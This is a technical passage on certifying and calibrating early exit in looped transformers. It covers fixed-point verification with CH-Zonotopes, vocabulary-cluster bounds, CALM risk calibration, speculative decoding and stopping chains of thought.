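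At equal loops per token, the 370-million-parameter model with separately trained loops predicted text slightly better than a model without a head, by 0.022 bits per byte. The advantage fell to 0.001 when Wu and colleagues counted the loops that a batch has to run. Generating one text at a time avoids the wait for slower tokens, but tokens that stop early then lack cache entries for later loops. Leaving these entries out made the model 0.035 bits per byte worse than the one without a head, while reusing each token's last entries made it 0.020 better. Even with reuse, it did not beat a model trained to always run about three loops.

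A halting head guarantees nothing about the full-depth answer, and it may not save any work. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *Looped Transformers* that the threshold in one released version of Ouro only determines which loop's logits the program returns, and that the program still runs all the remaining loops. Better scheduling can recover part of the saving. A system that fills vacant places in a batch with other tokens raised throughput on Ouro by 32% to 53%, but the test replayed previously recorded exit decisions, so it left out the time needed to make them.

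### Certified fixed points

Müller and colleagues proved robustness for networks that answer from a fixed point. They used monotone deep equilibrium models, whose weights have a form that guarantees exactly one fixed point for every input. Their verifier, Craft, works as follows:

1. It encloses the solver's state for every input in the perturbation set.
2. It passes this enclosure through one solver step with sound rules.
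3. It repeats step 2 until the new enclosure lies inside the previous one.
4. It applies further steps to tighten the enclosure, then checks the margins.

Once step 3 succeeds, every exact run that starts inside the enclosure stays inside it. Every run converges to the unique fixed point for its input, so the enclosure contains all of these fixed points.

Checking exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is intractable in high dimensions, so Müller and colleagues introduced the CH-Zonotope, which adds a box to a zonotope with exactly as many generators as dimensions. These generators form an invertible matrix A. To check whether a CH-Zonotope contains a second zonotope, the verifier writes the second one's generators as combinations of the columns of A. If the absolute coefficients for each column add up to at most 1, and the centres and boxes also fit, the CH-Zonotope contains the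 second zonotope. If the check fails, the second zonotope may still lie inside.

The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset. The time is the average per correctly classified image.

| Network | State size | ε | Correct | Attacks failed | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 16 s |
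| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41 s |

The best earlier method took about ten minutes per image on the second network and certified 24 images. Boxes alone certified none. Craft also had to enlarge its enclosures, since a slightly larger set is often easier to map into itself. Without this step, it found a valid enclosure for only 50 of the 100 images and certified nine.

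These certificates cover the fixed point, not a state at which the solver stops early, but the containment test can be adapted to early exit. Suppose a set E contains the current state, one loop maps E into itself, and token a scores highest at every state in E. Every later state then lies in E, so the token cannot change. This argument does not require the loop to contract or to have a unique fixed point.

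In the two-number example, interval arithmetic shows that one loop maps the box with s1 in [0.10, 0.135] and s2 in [0.05, 0.09] into [0.111, 0.1325] × [0.065, 0.0885], which lies inside the original box. Class 1 wins everywhere in the box because s1 is at least 0.10 and s2 is at most 0.09. The state is already in the box after two loops, so this test allows an exit one loop earlier than the contraction test. However, it requires more computation. Even IBP takes about as much as two loops, so the test saves computation only when many loops remain. For a transformer block, interval bounds would probably be too loose to show containment.

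### Local margins in recursive reasoners

In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved margins of this kind for small looped models that solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They used outward rounding to compute a lower bound on each margin over a box of states, then rechecked the bounds with exact fractions.

They aimed to show that changing the input can remove a fixed point that gives a wrong answer. They gradually varied the model's input embedding until a stable wrong fixed point met an unstable one and both disappeared. In 51 cases, they proved that the two points meet and disappear, and that the answer is still wrong around the meeting point. In one case, four wrong tokens each scored more than 7.2 above every rival token throughout the box around that point.

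The proofs do not certify early exit. The box of embeddings extends only about two billionths from its centre in each direction, and those embeddings need not represent any real puzzle. The states have at most 512 coordinates, and Shi, Fu and colleagues chose the cases for the proof. They tried 376 combinations of model, puzzle and changed input, and found 57 meeting points.

Shi, Fu and colleagues also state conditions under which a correct answer would persist. The loop must contract by a factor κ on a ball of radius R around the current state, the answer must be correct throughout the ball, and the next step must be no longer than (1 − κ)R. The state then stays in the ball, because one loop moves any point in it to within κR + (1 − κ)R = R of the centre. If δ is the length of the next step, the fixed point is at most δ/(1 − κ) from the current state. These conditions would supply the region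 that the contraction test needs, but the researchers did not verify them for any model.

### Searching only part of the vocabulary

An exact shortcut is available for the output matrix, which can take as much computation as several layers. CSV-Decode, published in November 2025, groups tokens with similar output vectors into clusters in advance. Let μ be the centroid of a cluster and ρ its radius, the largest distance from μ to any token vector in the cluster. For a final state h, every token b in the cluster satisfies

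w_b·h = μ·h + (w_b − μ)·h ≤ μ·h + ρ‖h‖.

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which limits a dot product to the product of the two vectors' lengths. The system examines clusters in order of their bounds and stops when the best logit found exceeds every remaining bound. In exact arithmetic, this guarantees that no unexamined token has a higher logit. If tokens have biases, each cluster's bound must also include its largest bias.

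For example, suppose the best logit so far is 12 and h has length 10. A cluster with a centroid score of 7 and a radius of 0.4 has a bound of 11, so the system can skip it. With a radius of 0.6, the bound is 13 and the system must compute the cluster's logits.

The bound is loose in high dimensions because it allows for a token that differs from the centroid in exactly the direction of h. If the difference points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its dot product with h is typically only 1/64 of the maximum. The method therefore has to examine much of the vocabulary unless the clusters are compact or one token scores far above the rest.

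The guarantee covers the argmax for the state h that the system already has. On its own, it does not justify skipping layers, but it could make the residual-update certificate cheaper to check. Let v_b be token b's output vector after applying the final gain, let μ and ρ now describe a cluster of these vectors, and let B be the total bound on the remaining updates. Token a is safe from the whole cluster if

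(v_a − μ)·r − ρ‖r‖ > (‖v_a − μ‖ + ρ)·B.

The left side is a lower bound on the gap for every token in the cluster, and the right side is an upper bound on how much the updates can reduce it. One check can therefore replace thousands, though it fails more often than separate checks would.

### Calibrating the exit threshold

CALM's calibration accepts some departures from the full-depth model and limits their average size. Schuster and colleagues choose a measure of loss between 0 and 1, such as the dissimilarity between the text generated with exits and the full-depth text. The user sets a tolerance δ for the expected loss and an allowed chance ε that the calibration fails. The procedure then runs on n calibration prompts:

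1. List the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the least.
2. For each one in turn, compute the average loss m over the prompts.
3. If m is below δ and exp(−2n(δ − m)²) is at most ε, accept the threshold and try the next one.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last accepted threshold.

The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability of observing an average loss as low as m if the true expected loss exceeds δ. Testing several thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because the procedure must accept the first bad threshold in the list before it can accept any other bad one, and it accepts that first one with probability at most ε.

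With 1,000 calibration prompts, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.061. The expected loss on new prompts is then at most 0.1, except for at most 5% of calibration samples. New prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so the guarantee would not hold if the prompts changed from summaries to arithmetic. The method requires one set of full-depth runs in advance, and the exit rule adds no computation afterwards.

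An expected loss of 0.1 could mean that every text changes a little or that one in ten changes completely. One stricter loss is 1 if any token differs from the full-depth text and 0 otherwise. If 299 random prompts all match, we can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, about three million prompts must all match. Even then, the guarantee does not identify which texts differ.

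The 2025 work on corrupted contexts used risk control with early exits to limit the average harm from misleading text in a prompt. It measured harm against the same model's performance without that text, so the guarantee does not require the early answer to match the full-depth one. The early answer can be better if the later layers rely too much on the misleading text.

### Checking drafts with the full model

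Speculative decoding preserves the full model's output without computing bounds. A faster model, or an early exit of the same model, drafts several tokens, and the full model then processes them all in one parallel pass. Under greedy decoding, the system accepts drafted tokens until one differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's choice, and discards the rest. Each token kept is the full model's argmax given the preceding text, so by induction the output matches that of ordinary greedy decoding. As with batching, rounding can still change the choice between tokens with nearly equal logits.

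Random sampling needs a different acceptance rule. Let p(x) be the full model's probability for token x and g(x) the draft's. The system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/g(x)). After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the positive part of p − g, rescaled to sum to 1. Token x is drafted and accepted with probability min(p(x), g(x)), and the replacement step adds the remaining p(x) − min(p(x), g(x)), so the system outputs x with probability p(x).

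In the invented example about Australia's capital, layer 10 gives Sydney 97.6% and Canberra 1.8%, while the full model gives them 11.9% and 88.0%. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each city, including 0.1% for Melbourne, gives a sum of 13.8%, so the system would reject most drafts. Layer 10's high confidence would not affect the correctness of the output.

The cost is that the full model runs every layer for every drafted token, including those it rejects. The method can still save time because hardware reads each layer's weights once for all the drafted tokens. If each draft is correct with probability α, independently of the others, k drafts yield on average

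(1 − α^(k+1))/(1 − α)

tokens per full pass, including the one that the full model always adds. For α = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.36 tokens. If drafting one token takes a quarter as long as a full pass, and checking all four takes as long as one ordinary pass, the system produces them in the time of two passes and is 1.68 times as fast. With α = 0.5, it produces only 1.94 tokens in the same time and is slightly slower than ordinary decoding.

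Early-exit models can draft tokens from their own intermediate states. Logan gives LayerSkip as an example, and Le and colleagues describe LoopSpec, which drafts tokens from the earlier loops of a looped model. A certificate would save more arithmetic than either, because the later layers would not have to run on certified tokens. On current hardware, however, that may save less time than checking several drafted tokens together.

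### Stopping a chain of thought

Cutting short a reasoning model's intermediate text, its chain of thought, could save thousands of complete forward passes but is much harder to certify than skipping layers. The remaining layers of a transformer are fixed in number, and normalization limits the size of their updates. The rest of a chain of thought has no comparable limit. Each new token becomes an input to every later step, so changing one token can change everything that follows.

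No answer could be certified over the obvious perturbation set, all possible continuations, because many of them contain a statement that the previous reasoning was wrong, followed by a different answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10^47 continuations of ten tokens. Greedy decoding produces only one of these, but finding it requires generating the text that the early stop was meant to avoid. Using a smaller set would require a proof that the model's continuation must stay within it, and nothing like the contraction test provides such a proof for text.

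Practical methods therefore use signs that the answer has settled. Certaindex measures whether a model's intermediate answers have stopped changing as it reasons. Turning this stability into a probability requires assuming that later answers will behave like those already observed.

In the simplest version, each new intermediate answer differs from the current one with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. The probability of ten agreements in a row is then (1 − p)^10, which is below 5% only if p is above 26%. So after ten matching answers, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 26%, and the chance that at least one of several later answers differs could be higher.

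The assumption that successive intermediate answers are independent is also doubtful, because they come from nearly the same text and can all repeat one mistake until the model corrects it. Many agreeing answers may then provide little more evidence than one. Calibrating on complete chains of thought avoids this assumption by measuring how often an early stop changes the final answer. The resulting guarantee, like CALM's, holds on average over similar problems, and obtaining it requires running every calibration problem to the end.
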